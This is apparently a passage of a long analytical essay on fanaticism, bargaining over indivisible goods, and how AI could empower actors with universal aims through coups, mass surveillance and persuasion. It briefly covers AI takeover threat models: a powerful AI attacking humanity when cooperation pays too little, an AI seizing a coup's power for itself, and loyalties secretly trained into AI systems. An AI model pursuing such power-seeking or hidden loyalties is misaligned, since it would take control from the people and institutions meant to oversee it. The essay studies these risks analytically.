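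An earlier study by Russell Leng and Patrick Regan, which E-International Relations describes, did find that religious differences hindered mediation. It covered more than 700 mediation attempts between 1945 and 1995, and Leng and Regan thought such differences made it harder for the two sides to communicate. Poor communication is a different obstacle from an indivisible issue, and a good mediator might be able to remove it.

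It is less clear that religion makes civil wars more likely to start. In *Getting Religion?*, Toft (2007) found that Islam was involved in a disproportionate number of civil wars between 1940 and 2000. She proposed that embattled politicians try to look more devout than their rivals when they think it will help them survive. In this theory, the politicians needn't be sincere, but they may later find it hard to back down in front of sincere followers.

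Bormann, Cederman and Vogt (2024), in *Getting Religion Wrong*, found that religious divisions were no more likely than linguistic ones to lead to civil conflict. They also found no sign that the kind of competition Toft described drives conflicts in Arab or Muslim-majority countries. Toft later compiled a list of 41 civil wars in which religion was central, but she noted that its role was ambiguous or disputed in 19 of them. In Kashmir, for instance, Islamists largely replaced a secular nationalist movement only after the fighting had begun. None of this contradicts Svensson, because religious demands could make wars harder to end without making them more common.

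Svensson's result could still have another cause. Rebels may adopt religious demands after negotiations have failed, and governments may refuse to talk to Islamists whom they regard as terrorists. Nilsson and Svensson caution in *Mapping armed conflicts over Islamist claims* that a group with religious arguments may really be after money or power. Such conflicts are also not hopeless. Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *Resolving Jihadists Conflicts?* reports that fourteen Islamist armed groups have set up political parties as part of a move to peaceful politics. It also found that once the two sides agree on how to handle the religious dispute, they can negotiate about everything else.

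### Holy places

Holy places look like the clearest cases of indivisible issues. The political scientist Ron Hassner, whose work Powell summarizes, argues that people often see sacred places as inherently indivisible, and that disputed land in general comes to seem less divisible the longer a dispute lasts. Stacie Goddard, another political scientist, thinks whether an issue is indivisible depends on how leaders justify their claims during bargaining. If they are right, an issue that could be divided at first may become indivisible later.

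The best-known example is the hill in Jerusalem that Jews call the Temple Mount, the holiest site in Judaism. Al-Aqsa Mosque, the third holiest in Islam, stands on it. Nobody can build a second one, so the site would stay scarce even if both peoples became very rich. Jews and Muslims have still shared it to some extent. After Israel captured the hill in 1967, it took charge of security but left a Muslim religious trust to run the site, and for decades it let Jews visit but not pray there. In Hebron, Jews and Muslims use separate parts of the Cave of the Patriarchs, and each community has the whole building to itself for about ten days a year.

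These arrangements show that people can divide control of a building even if its holiness is indivisible. But Israel largely imposed both of them, and many people on each side resent them. Leaders who offer more than their followers will accept also take a personal risk. A Jewish extremist murdered Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995 for agreeing to hand over land to the Palestinians. Rabin himself was prepared to divide the land, so his case is close to what Fearon suspected about indivisible issues.

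### How sacred values bend

People will give up some values they call sacred if the offer is good enough. In laboratory experiments, mostly on North American students, participants were outraged by the idea of trading a sacred value for money but then changed their position fairly easily. Some researchers concluded that most such values are "pseudosacred". Ginges and colleagues replied that the scenarios were unrealistic and that the students, unlike settlers and refugees, had nothing at stake in them.

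Outside the laboratory, the evidence is mixed. The Lakota Sioux are poor, but they have refused hundreds of millions of dollars in compensation for the Black Hills, which the United States took from them in 1877. Atran and Axelrod cite Hitler as another example, because he turned down huge sums offered to change the racial status of a few Austrian Jews. But he did make exceptions, including one in 1939 for the sisters of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who obtained a safer racial classification after their family handed over a large amount of gold. The Nazis were sometimes willing to bend even their central doctrine for money, though hardly any of their victims could pay.

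Leaders reinterpret their values more often than they give them up. The United States demanded Japan's unconditional surrender in the Second World War, but many Japanese would have died to protect their emperor. The Americans let him keep his title and liberty and still called the surrender unconditional. David Ben-Gurion, later Israel's first prime minister, accepted a partition of Palestine that left out Jerusalem and the biblical land of Judea, because he put statehood first. He meant the concession to be temporary, but later in life he argued against Jewish settlement in the West Bank and Gaza. Yasser Arafat led the Palestine Liberation Organization to recognize Israel while the constitution of Fatah, his party within it, still called for the eradication of Zionism.

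It can be hard to tell whether people have given up a goal or only postponed it, even for the people themselves. Stalin postponed world revolution indefinitely without renouncing it, and the churches that made peace in 1648 went on claiming to be the one true faith. But a goal that believers keep postponing may stop guiding what they do, especially once a generation has grown up without expecting to see it fulfilled.

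A tactical truce can end much sooner. When Lenin accepted the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk in March 1918, he made the choice that is rational in Fearon's model for a government with almost no chance of winning. He told his party that it needed a breathing space. The Soviet government annulled the treaty that November, two days after Germany signed an armistice with the Western Allies on November 11. The episode shows that a revolutionary who thinks any means are justified can make large concessions, and why his enemies might not trust a deal with him.

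Hamas's offers of a *hudna*, or truce, raised the same question. The group's founder, Ahmed Yassin, offered Israel ten years of peace in return for all the land it had captured in 1967. He said at various times that the truce could be renewed for thirty, forty or a hundred years, but that Hamas would never recognize Israel. The model for such truces is the ten-year treaty that Muhammad made in 628 with the Quraysh, the tribe that ruled Mecca. The treaty broke down within two years, after allies of the Quraysh attacked a tribe allied with Muhammad. He then took Mecca.

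Ami Ayalon, a former head of Israel's internal security service, told Atran and Axelrod that a truce could allow dialogue if it banned preparations for an attack and left open some later form of recognition. Many other Israelis thought Hamas would use a truce to prepare for war. Hamas's attack in October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people, strengthened their case, although Israel had never accepted Yassin's terms. A truce that both sides keep renewing could give them most of the benefits of a peace treaty without requiring either to renounce anything sacred. But if one side expects to become much stronger, the other has the same reason to attack first as B in Powell's model.

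## Dividing resources and competing for them

In the bargaining examples so far, each unit of territory was worth the same to its owner, however much he already had. Few people value things that way. A family gains less from a second house than from its first, and hardly anything from a tenth. But a missionary may care about the millionth convert as much as the first. The family and the missionary differ in resource appetite, meaning how much a value system gains from each further unit of resources when it already has many.

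Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that whether a fairly powerful AI would attack humanity or cooperate depends mainly on how much it expects to gain from cooperation, compared with what it would get from a successful or failed attack. The same comparison applies to human rivals. An AI would gain little by attacking if people could satisfy its demands with few resources. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* makes a similar argument about how developers should treat their own systems.

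### How appetite affects the choice of war

Suppose two equally strong rivals can split 100 units evenly or fight over them. Each has an even chance of winning. Fighting destroys 10 units, so the winner gets 90 and the loser gets nothing.

| What a rival values | An even split | War | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every unit equally | 50 | 45 | Split |
| Further units less and less (the square root of what he holds) | 7.1 | 4.7 | Split |
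| Only total victory (worth 1) | 0 | 0.5 | War |

The first rival slightly prefers the split, but he would fight if he thought his chance of winning was above 56%. The second would fight only if he thought his chance was above about 75%. He values war no more than a guaranteed 22.5 units, so he would give up more than half of his share to avoid it. The third would fight at any odds, because half the territory is worth nothing to him.

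A rival can be less extreme than the third and still prefer war. If the value he places on resources rises as a power of the amount he holds, he will fight when doubling his holdings would make him more than about 2.3 times as well off. Someone who mainly wants to be stronger than everyone else might value resources this way.

It can be hard to tell from a stated goal how much someone will want. *Can the AI be satisfied*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of an AI that only wants a car to be red. The AI could still use more and more resources to become more certain that the car is red and to stop anyone from ever painting it blue. The same can be true of rulers. Stalin justified his control of Eastern Europe after 1945 as protection against another invasion from the west, and a ruler who feels safe only when nobody could attack him has no obvious point at which to stop expanding.

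### Trading across moral differences

Groups that want different things can often do better by trading than by splitting resources evenly. In *Moral Trade* (2015), Toby Ord described how people with different moral views can make exchanges that each considers an improvement. For example, someone who worries about farm animals might give money to the poor if someone who worries about poverty stops eating meat. Ord pointed out that each person has to trust that the other will keep the bargain and wouldn't have done the same thing anyway.

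In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the idea to the far future. They suppose that most people want a pleasant, familiar kind of society, while a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of well-being. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other galaxy within reach, both get a future close to the best they could imagine.

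Sometimes two groups can use the same resources. If one values only happiness and the other only wisdom, they might create a society of people who are both happy and wise, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call a "hybrid" good. Suppose each group controls 50 units of resources, and this society gives each group 80% as much value per unit as its own ideal would. Pooling all 100 units is then worth 80 to each group, compared with 50 if each pursued its own ideal separately.

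Groups with similar values may have less to trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two people who both think worship is extremely important but worship different gods. Nobody can worship both gods at once, so there is no hybrid good that would satisfy both, and either believer could probably make a better deal with an environmentalist. Catholics and Lutherans in the German town of Bautzen have shared a church since the Reformation, but by dividing the building, with Catholics worshipping in the choir and Lutherans in the nave.

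Two groups gain the least from trade when both always want more resources and each wants to use them for something very specific. If each wants to fill the universe with its own ideal kind of life, hardly any compromise would be better for either group than keeping its own share and using it as it likes.

### Whether wealth makes compromise easier

A group that only wants a peaceful country of its own would need a tiny fraction of what an interstellar civilization might own, so others could give it everything it wanted while giving up almost nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend doing this for every view that is this easy to satisfy. They also expect advanced AI to make deals easier to find and enforce.

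But wealth also changes what people want to do with additional resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse represent a person's values as f(x) + y, where x is what she spends on herself, y is what she spends on her ideals, and f rises more and more slowly. Suppose f(x) is 10 ln x. Another unit spent on herself then adds about 10/x, while a unit spent on her ideals always adds 1, so she does best to spend 10 units on herself and the rest on her ideals. With 12 units, she spends 2 on her ideals, or 17%, and with 1,000 she spends 990, or 99%.

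A rich person's ideals might be generous, but they might also involve building shrines to herself or a holy empire. Rich people may be harder to satisfy than poor people, because the only things they still want are ones they can never have enough of. This is a reason to negotiate early over how to divide resources, while a comfortable life would still satisfy most people.

The very rich have shown little sign of such a shift toward ideals so far. MacAskill and Moorhouse put billionaires' total wealth at around $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% return. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. They may be saving the rest to spend on ideals later, or they may simply want to stay rich.

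### Threats

People who can trade can also make threats. Suppose Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that Alice could threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed, whereas he could refuse an ordinary trade without losing anything.

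Even a few threats carried out could cancel most of the gains from trade. Suppose people spend 99% of all resources on good things and 1% on carrying out threats. If each unit spent on threats does as much harm as a unit spent on good things does good, the future is worth 99 − 1 = 98. If it does 100 times as much harm, the future is worth 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than no future at all. Many people do think the badness of torture far outweighs the goodness of any pleasure the same resources could produce.

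Fanatics are well placed to make such threats, which are as believable as their threats of war. Decent people are less willing to make them, and could lose most of what they own to people who do. Most legal systems ban threats to commit crimes, but they weren't designed for cases like Alice's, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that everyone would accept a law that reliably covered such cases.

Tobias Baumann proposed a defense in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018). Bob could have an AI negotiate for him and design it to care as much about some harmless object as about animals. Alice would then do just as well by threatening the object, and nobody would suffer if she carried out the threat. This might work against someone who only wants Bob's money, but a fanatic who wants the suffering itself has no reason to threaten the object instead.

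Researchers have published little on the subject, partly because explaining how threats work might encourage people to make them. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* notes that catastrophic failures to cooperate could also happen between people who use powerful AI tools for narrow tasks, so the problem may arise before superintelligence exists.

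### Creeds that object to distant people

Dividing territory works best when each side mainly cares about what happens on its own land. Some believers also hate how other people live, however far away. Suppose one of the two rivals in the earlier 100-unit example gains 1 from every unit under his creed and loses k from every unit under another. An even split is worth 50 − 50k to him, and war is worth 45 − 45k.

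He prefers the split if k is less than 1 and war if k is more than 1. When k is more than 1, he minds a unit of his rival's way of life more than he values a unit of his own, so he benefits when war destroys 10 units. At k = 2, for example, the split is worth −50 to him and war −45.

He would still accept peace if he were given more land. At k = 2 he would rather have 52 units than fight, and however large k becomes, he never needs more than 55. A rival who only cares about his own land expects 45 from war, so he would do at least as well by agreeing. But if the rival felt the same way he does, each would demand more than half, and no division would satisfy both.

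The calculation assumes that halving the amount of sin halves how much the believer minds it. If he thinks nobody anywhere may worship a false god, he is more like the rival who values only total victory, and no amount of land will satisfy him while any unbelievers remain. Liberals can have this attitude too, and many would refuse to let a state torture its people forever in exchange for a few extra galaxies.

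People with universalizing values want others to change their behavior, and sometimes they can pay them to do it. Under a treaty of 1817, Britain gave Spain £400,000 to stop trading in slaves. In 1833 Parliament voted £20 million to compensate slaveholders in most of the British Empire. Both deals were cheaper than a war, but the enslaved people received none of the money, and traders kept bringing slaves to Spanish Cuba illegally for decades.

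How much people object can also depend on whether their neighbors' behavior affects them. In 1657 the Puritan colonies around Rhode Island urged it to expel its Quakers, who kept crossing the border to preach, but Rhode Island refused. Massachusetts later hanged four Quakers who had come back after being banished, but it didn't invade Rhode Island to get rid of the rest. The Puritans thought Quakers endangered souls everywhere, but they were mostly unwilling to fight that danger outside their own colonies.

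### The selection argument

Even a fair division of resources might not last. If some groups put all their resources into growth while others spend resources on enjoying life, the groups focused on growth may end up with nearly everything without attacking anyone.

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) developed this idea while asking why we see no signs of aliens. In his model, colonists settle a star, build up resources there, and launch "seeds" toward other stars. Many seeds are lost on the way. Whoever reaches a star first keeps it, because it would be hard to enforce property rights against ships traveling near the speed of light.

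If each colony at the front of the wave produced more than one new colony on average, some colonists could launch their seeds a little earlier or send them a little farther. They would have fewer surviving descendants, but still enough to grow in number, and those descendants would become the new front. This would continue until each colony at the front was barely replacing itself. By then, anyone who used resources for something other than speed would have fallen behind. Hanson compared the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

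Hanson's result holds only if colonists' values vary or mutate, colonies are free to act on those values, and the wave travels long enough for selection to outweigh everything else. He acknowledged that later work should consider property rights and other ways for colonies to coordinate. If the first colonists could agree on who owned which stars, and enforce the agreement, they would have much less reason to race.

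Carlsmith's *Can Goodness Compete?* (2025) separates two problems that people often confuse. The first is a wasteful race, such as an arms race, in which everyone would prefer to slow down, so a reliable agreement would help them all. The second involves what he calls "locusts", who value growth and consumption for their own sake and might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. An agreement can't help with locusts because they wouldn't want to stop.

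Carlsmith's other examples are closer to real fanatics. People who refuse to lie or exploit others may lose to people who will, and people who stop to ask whether a plan is wrong may lose to people who don't. He isn't sure how common such advantages are. He also doubts that competitiveness has a single ranking, since a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses on land.

Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of control over competition, such as a ban on creating agents with locust-like values. He finds this frightening, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so they couldn't overthrow him. Caplan's warning about world government also applies, since a fanatic could take over whatever authority enforced the ban.

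### Expanding first and enjoying later

Carl Shulman gave a more optimistic answer in 2012. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* reports his argument that people who want to create many rich, happy lives would be nearly as expansionist as locusts. They could settle as much of space as possible at full speed and only then start creating happy lives. Each ship would only need to carry instructions for what to do later, which would take up a tiny part of its memory.

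In Shulman's illustration, carrying these instructions slows a ship by one part in a trillion, so after 10 billion light-years it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. Because the universe is expanding, most galaxies are already out of reach, and the race would end before this lag made much difference. If space went on forever, even a tiny difference in speed would eventually decide who got nearly everything. Computers can also check copies of their instructions for errors, so values might change far less than genes do.

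The plan depends on people being willing to wait, and *Why we may expect our successors not to care about suffering* argues that some goals can't be postponed. People who want to create happy minds can do it later, but people who want to prevent suffering would have to let the settlers cause it in the meantime. A religion that requires everyone to obey its laws now would have a similar difficulty.

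If Shulman is right, fanatics gain little from being fanatical about expansion, since others can copy their strategy. With every group, fanatics included, using the same strategy, each would keep roughly the share of resources it had when the race began, as long as it could defend what it settled. A group's power beforehand would then matter more than how well its values suit growth.

### Growing by saving and having children

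On Earth, small differences in growth can matter within centuries. Suppose a group owns 1% of all resources, and its holdings grow one percentage point a year faster than everyone else's. The others start with 99 times as much, so with continuous growth the group catches up when e^(0.01t) = 99, or after about 460 years. After another 460 years it owns 99%. If it started with only 0.1%, it would need about 690 years to catch up. If it started with 1% but grew ten percentage points faster, it would need about 46.

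A group could grow its wealth one percentage point faster each year just by saving more. If investments return 5% a year, people who reinvest everything grow 5% richer each year, while people who spend a fifth of their returns grow 4% richer. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that altruists might gain ground this way because they care about people who will live later, but a patient fanatic could do the same. Someone might also settle the most important questions about the future long before these differences matter.

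Religious groups can also grow by having more children. The political scientist Eric Kaufmann argued in *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* (2010) that strict believers will become a larger share of the population this century, because they have large families and keep most of their children in the faith, while secular people have too few children to replace themselves. Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jews, who have more than six children per woman, grew from about 10% of the country's population in 2009 to nearly 14% in 2023.

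Projecting such trends far ahead gives absurd results. There are about 400,000 Amish in the United States. If they kept doubling every twenty years and the rest of the population grew by 0.5% a year, the Amish would be a majority in about 230 years. But by then there would be a billion of them, far more than their way of farming could support.

High birth rates can also end suddenly. Catholic Quebec had some of the largest families in the industrialized world until the 1960s, when people left the Church in large numbers and the birth rate fell below replacement. In Iran, births per woman dropped from more than six in the early 1980s to about two by 2000, under a government of clerics who came to support family planning. Sects also lose some of the children born into them. If women in a sect have four children each and half of those children leave, the sect barely maintains its numbers.

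Selection by birth rate also doesn't particularly favor people who want to rule others. The Amish and most ultra-Orthodox Jews have little interest in converting outsiders. The Shakers, a Christian sect that did seek converts, required celibacy and have almost died out.

### What dogmatism costs

Dogmatic groups have some advantages in competition. In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003), Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler studied 83 American communes, mostly from the nineteenth century, and found that religious communes that demanded more sacrifices from their members lasted longer. Strict rules may drive away people who aren't committed and help the rest trust one another. But the same strictness may work badly for a government that has to manage an economy or win a war.

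Dogmatic governments often have poor information, because people are afraid to report bad news. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials competed to claim record harvests. The government announced 375 million tons of grain for 1958, nearly twice the real figure, and took grain from villages as if the reports were true. A government that thinks its doctrine can't be wrong is also slow to recognize failures.

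Dogmatists turn away people who could help them. After what Stalin had done to Ukraine, many Ukrainians welcomed German troops in 1941. A less dogmatic conqueror would have had good reason to treat them well, but the Nazis considered them racially inferior and sent more than two million to Germany for forced labor, which helped turn potential allies into enemies.

The Nazis also drove out some of their best scientists. Their civil service law of April 1933 led to the dismissal of nearly a fifth of the mathematicians at German universities. The physicist Hans Bethe lost his post because his mother came from a Jewish family. Ten years later he was leading the theoretical division at Los Alamos, where the United States built the first atomic bombs.

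Dogmatic groups also have to spend resources on staying orthodox. Carlsmith notes that people who don't mind their descendants' values changing can save the resources that others spend on preventing it. A fanatical empire has to pay for censors and police, and if it spread to other stars, it would have to keep distant colonies loyal too.

Together, these costs could easily exceed one percentage point of growth a year, enough to cancel the advantage in the earlier calculation. But that depends on whether leaders apply their dogma everywhere. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko convinced Stalin that genetics was a false, capitalist science. The Soviet government banned it in 1948, and Soviet biology suffered for years. A similar campaign against relativity and quantum mechanics was due to culminate in a conference in 1949. Officials canceled the conference, apparently after physicists warned them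 that the atomic bomb depended on both theories, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb that August.

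## What AI changes for an actor with universal aims

Rulers who fought for a creed needed soldiers, taxpayers, informers and converts, any of whom could refuse to cooperate. AI could do the work of some of these people and change the minds of others. As of December 2026, it can read most of what a population writes, and it can win people over in conversation, at least for a while. Armies, factories and police forces still need people, so claims that AI could replace those people are forecasts.

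### Soldiers and officials

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev, but the coup collapsed within three days. The KGB's elite Alpha unit had refused orders to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and his supporters had gathered, whereas robots designed to obey would have carried them out.

*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson and two co-authors, describes three ways AI could make a coup easier. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is openly loyal to him. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a loyalty into systems that the army or civil service later adopts. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

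A reader of the report pointed out that the plotter would have to trust the AI to seize power and then hand it to him, and that he couldn't easily use people to keep the AI under control at the same time. An AI with its own goals could keep the power for itself. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but perhaps not one who is sure that God is on his side.

Loyal AI would help other ambitious people at least as much as it helped fanatics. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* lists fervent mass followings among the advantages of fanatical movements. If AI can do what followers do, a ruler without believers can use it instead, and fanatical movements lose some of that advantage. The biggest change may be for very small groups. A sect with 200 members could never have staffed a government, but it might if it controlled enough loyal AI.

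AI will probably replace clerks before soldiers, since permits and tax returns can be processed without robots. But nobody has yet used AI to take over a country, and military drones still need people to build, supply and usually steer them. Even a successful coup would give a group with universal aims control of only one state. To govern everyone else, the group would have to defeat the other states or outgrow them.

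### Economic weight

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), also by Davidson, examines whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI and robots that can do mental and physical work. As in MacAskill and Moorhouse's toy model, growth would then keep speeding up and widen an early lead.

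In Davidson's version, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size Y, so that dY/dt = kY², and a larger country pulls ahead of a smaller one even if both start at the same time. An economy that starts at Y₀ reaches Y₀/(1 − kY₀t) after t years. Suppose country A starts with 2 units of output and country B with 1, and k is 0.01. A grows by 2% a year at first and B by 1%. A is 3 times as large as B after 25 years, 6 times after 40 and 51 times after 49. The formula gives A infinite output in year 50, so it must break down before then, but A could be dominant by that time. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

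Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output, and the countries that produce the other 75% would outgrow it if they all traded with one another. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

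The leader would also have to stop other countries from copying its technology, and Davidson finds this the most convincing objection. If American companies develop AGI first, they will want to sell its services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. American AI would then teach German workers to build robots in German factories, and Germany would have the robots. The US government could ban such sales, but American companies would lose a lot of money and might lose customers to Chinese rivals.

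Davidson thinks a country would make that sacrifice only if it were unusually well coordinated. A country might be that coordinated if a small group had taken power in a coup and was running the economy through obedient AI. A bloc of allies might also make the sacrifice for ideological or national security reasons, and he sees American export controls on AI chips as an early step in that direction.

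Ideology might also help to hold such a bloc together. Imagine 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them cut off the other 49 and outgrow them, 26 of the winners could then do the same to the other 25. People who foresee this may refuse to join the 51. Davidson suggests that a bloc united by an ideology such as a belief in democracy could reasonably expect that no smaller group within it would later find an equally motivating ideology that excluded the rest. But a shared creed has often failed to prevent such splits. China and the Soviet Union were both communist, yet their troops fought on the border in 1969.

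A reader who replied to the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* was less worried about copying. The reader argued that once AI systems do the research, few or no people will know the important secrets, so spies will have hardly anyone to recruit. The reader thought that even a small nation could then outgrow the world if it had a large enough head start in AI and other countries didn't attack or isolate it. The conclusion depends mostly on those conditions, and no small nation has such a head start now.

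A leader might also take resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that controlled the rest of the solar system would have far more energy than all its rivals combined. Davidson isn't sure whether the first country to arrive could take nearly everything. If a country with 60% of world output could take only 60% of the solar system, expanding into space wouldn't make it dominant, but doing so could preserve a lead that would otherwise disappear. For example, a country that briefly had 90% of world output could claim 90% of the solar system, and its rivals would still be short of energy after they had caught up in technology.

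The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids states to claim territory in space, but a state strong enough to do this could probably ignore it.

Few universalizing actors could take this route. The states that Althaus and colleagues call clearly fanatical account for far too little of world output. A bloc that produced more than half of it would have to include the United States or China, so its ideology would most likely be some version of liberalism or communism.

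### Dissent

In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and more than 170,000 informers in a country of 16 million people. The Stasi could open letters and tap phones, but people had to read the letters and listen to the calls. AI can now do that work cheaply. If a government recorded everything that 16 million people said, at 16,000 words per person per day, the transcripts would come to about 340 billion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). At 10 cents per million tokens, a price developers were already charging for small models in 2025, a model could read all of it for about $34,000 a day. Recording and transcribing the speech would cost much more.

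Such a system would make many mistakes. Suppose one person in 1,000 is organizing against the government in a country of 16 million. If the system finds all of them but also flags 1% of everyone else, its list will include 16,000 organizers and about 160,000 people who have done nothing. This is a serious problem for a government that has to justify its arrests in court. A government that thinks any means are justified could arrest all 176,000, though it would need a lot of police and prisons.

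According to Chinese government documents that journalists published in 2019, a data system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang, in western China, as suspicious during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps, which the documents call "education and training". The system was older than today's language models, and the regional government had recruited a huge police force to act on its reports.

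People have begun to use newer models for such work. In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning a user, apparently linked to the Chinese government, who had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a tool to track the travel of "Uyghur-related" people. OpenAI had no evidence that anyone had built the tool.

Knowing who the dissidents are doesn't always save a regime. The Stasi knew a great deal about the protesters of 1989, but East Germany's leaders could no longer rely on Soviet troops, and in Leipzig that October their own forces stood aside while some 70,000 people marched. Surveillance becomes much more dangerous when a government also has police who will always follow orders, but for now police have to be human, and humans can refuse.

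### Converts

A creed doesn't need to coerce people it can persuade. The difficulty of persuading people is the human constraint on expansion for which AI's effects are best documented. In most experiments on AI persuasion, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchange messages with an AI for several minutes, and then rate their agreement again.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on British political issues. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes a study in *Nature* in which AI tried to win over supporters of Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 election. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders, including world champion debaters.

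Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had AI argue for or against it (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*). Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) had AI argue against new conspiracy theories in the days after the July 2024 attempt to kill Trump and the September 2025 murder of the activist Charlie Kirk (*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*).

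| Study | People | Change right after the conversation | What remained later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 | About 9 to 12 points for the leading models | 36–42% of the effect after one month, for one model |
| *Nature* study of US voters | Over 2,300 | About 2 to 4 points toward the opposing candidate | About a third after one month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 4,055, of whom 2,782 took part again | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
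| Costello and colleagues, first of four experiments | 1,092 | 13.6 points toward the theory or 12.1 away from it | Researchers corrected the false claims immediately |
| Costello and colleagues, new theories | 1,514 | About 7 points away from the theory | Mixed results after one to two months |

The figure of a third for the voter study comes from a commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, which reports that the immediate shift was larger than the average effect of political advertising. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and according to Nature Asia (2025), it isn't clear whether the effects would carry over to real politics.

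AI beat every kind of human persuader in the 2026 comparison. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. The debaters had 21 days' notice and could earn cash prizes of up to £1,000. Some later practiced for eight hours against the AI that had beaten them but still lost. In another experiment, AI and professional fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised about 15 pence more per person, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

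AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from how much information it can supply. The debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words per message, while the AI wrote 294 in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than the debaters who had practiced against it. In the 2025 experiments, telling a model to provide facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive, while tailoring its arguments to the individual added less than one point.

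Claims don't have to be true to persuade people. In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. In the 2026 comparison, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt lied to (a correlation of 0.05).

Persuasion by AI could help a dogmatic movement, but it also works against false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran two experiments with 2,193 American adults to find out why conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. The effect changed little when they told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, shortened the AI's replies, or replaced the conversation with a single message. It became much smaller only when they told the AI to persuade people without facts or arguments.

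That result applies to some creeds more than others. AI can show a believer that a conspiracy didn't happen, but it has no comparable evidence about whether God wants everyone to obey a certain law. Correcting a belief also doesn't necessarily change what people are willing to do. After the Kirk murder, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracies but not support for political violence, which was very low to begin with. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that such conversations also don't give people a lasting ability to spot falsehoods themselves.

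The conspiracy experiments give some idea of what happens when one AI misleads people and another corrects them. In the first experiment, people who had talked to the misleading AI then talked to another copy of the model, which rebutted its false claims. They ended up believing the theory about 6 points less than they had at the start. AI arguing against a theory also moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for AI arguing in favor.

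Safeguards also helped. Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments cut its ability to promote conspiracies by about two-thirds, and a newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. A state that trains its own model and blocks foreign ones can leave out the safeguards and keep its citizens from hearing the corrections.

Moving someone 12 points on a policy question is much less than converting them. The converts Stark studied mostly joined through people they were close to, and a stranger's chatbot offers no such tie. An assistant that someone uses every day might come closer to offering one. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that AI advisers became more persuasive after they had been helpful, while human advisers did not. No experiment has yet tested what happens when an assistant spends years earning someone's trust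 and then recommends a religion.

Some people already ask AI about changing their religion. Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, told 20 models that a user had belonged to one religion all his life and felt drawn to another. The tests covered all 182 ordered pairs of 14 religious identities, including atheism and agnosticism. None of the models urged anyone to convert, but all responded more warmly to some changes than to others. On average, they encouraged people to join Catholicism, Sikhism and the Bahá'í faith more than to leave them, and did the opposite for atheism, agnosticism and Jehovah's Witnesses. The researchers don't claim that this is bias, since religions differ in how they treat newcomers and in what they require of members. But even a small nudge could matter if a model gives it to millions of people.

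### Adherents made by copying

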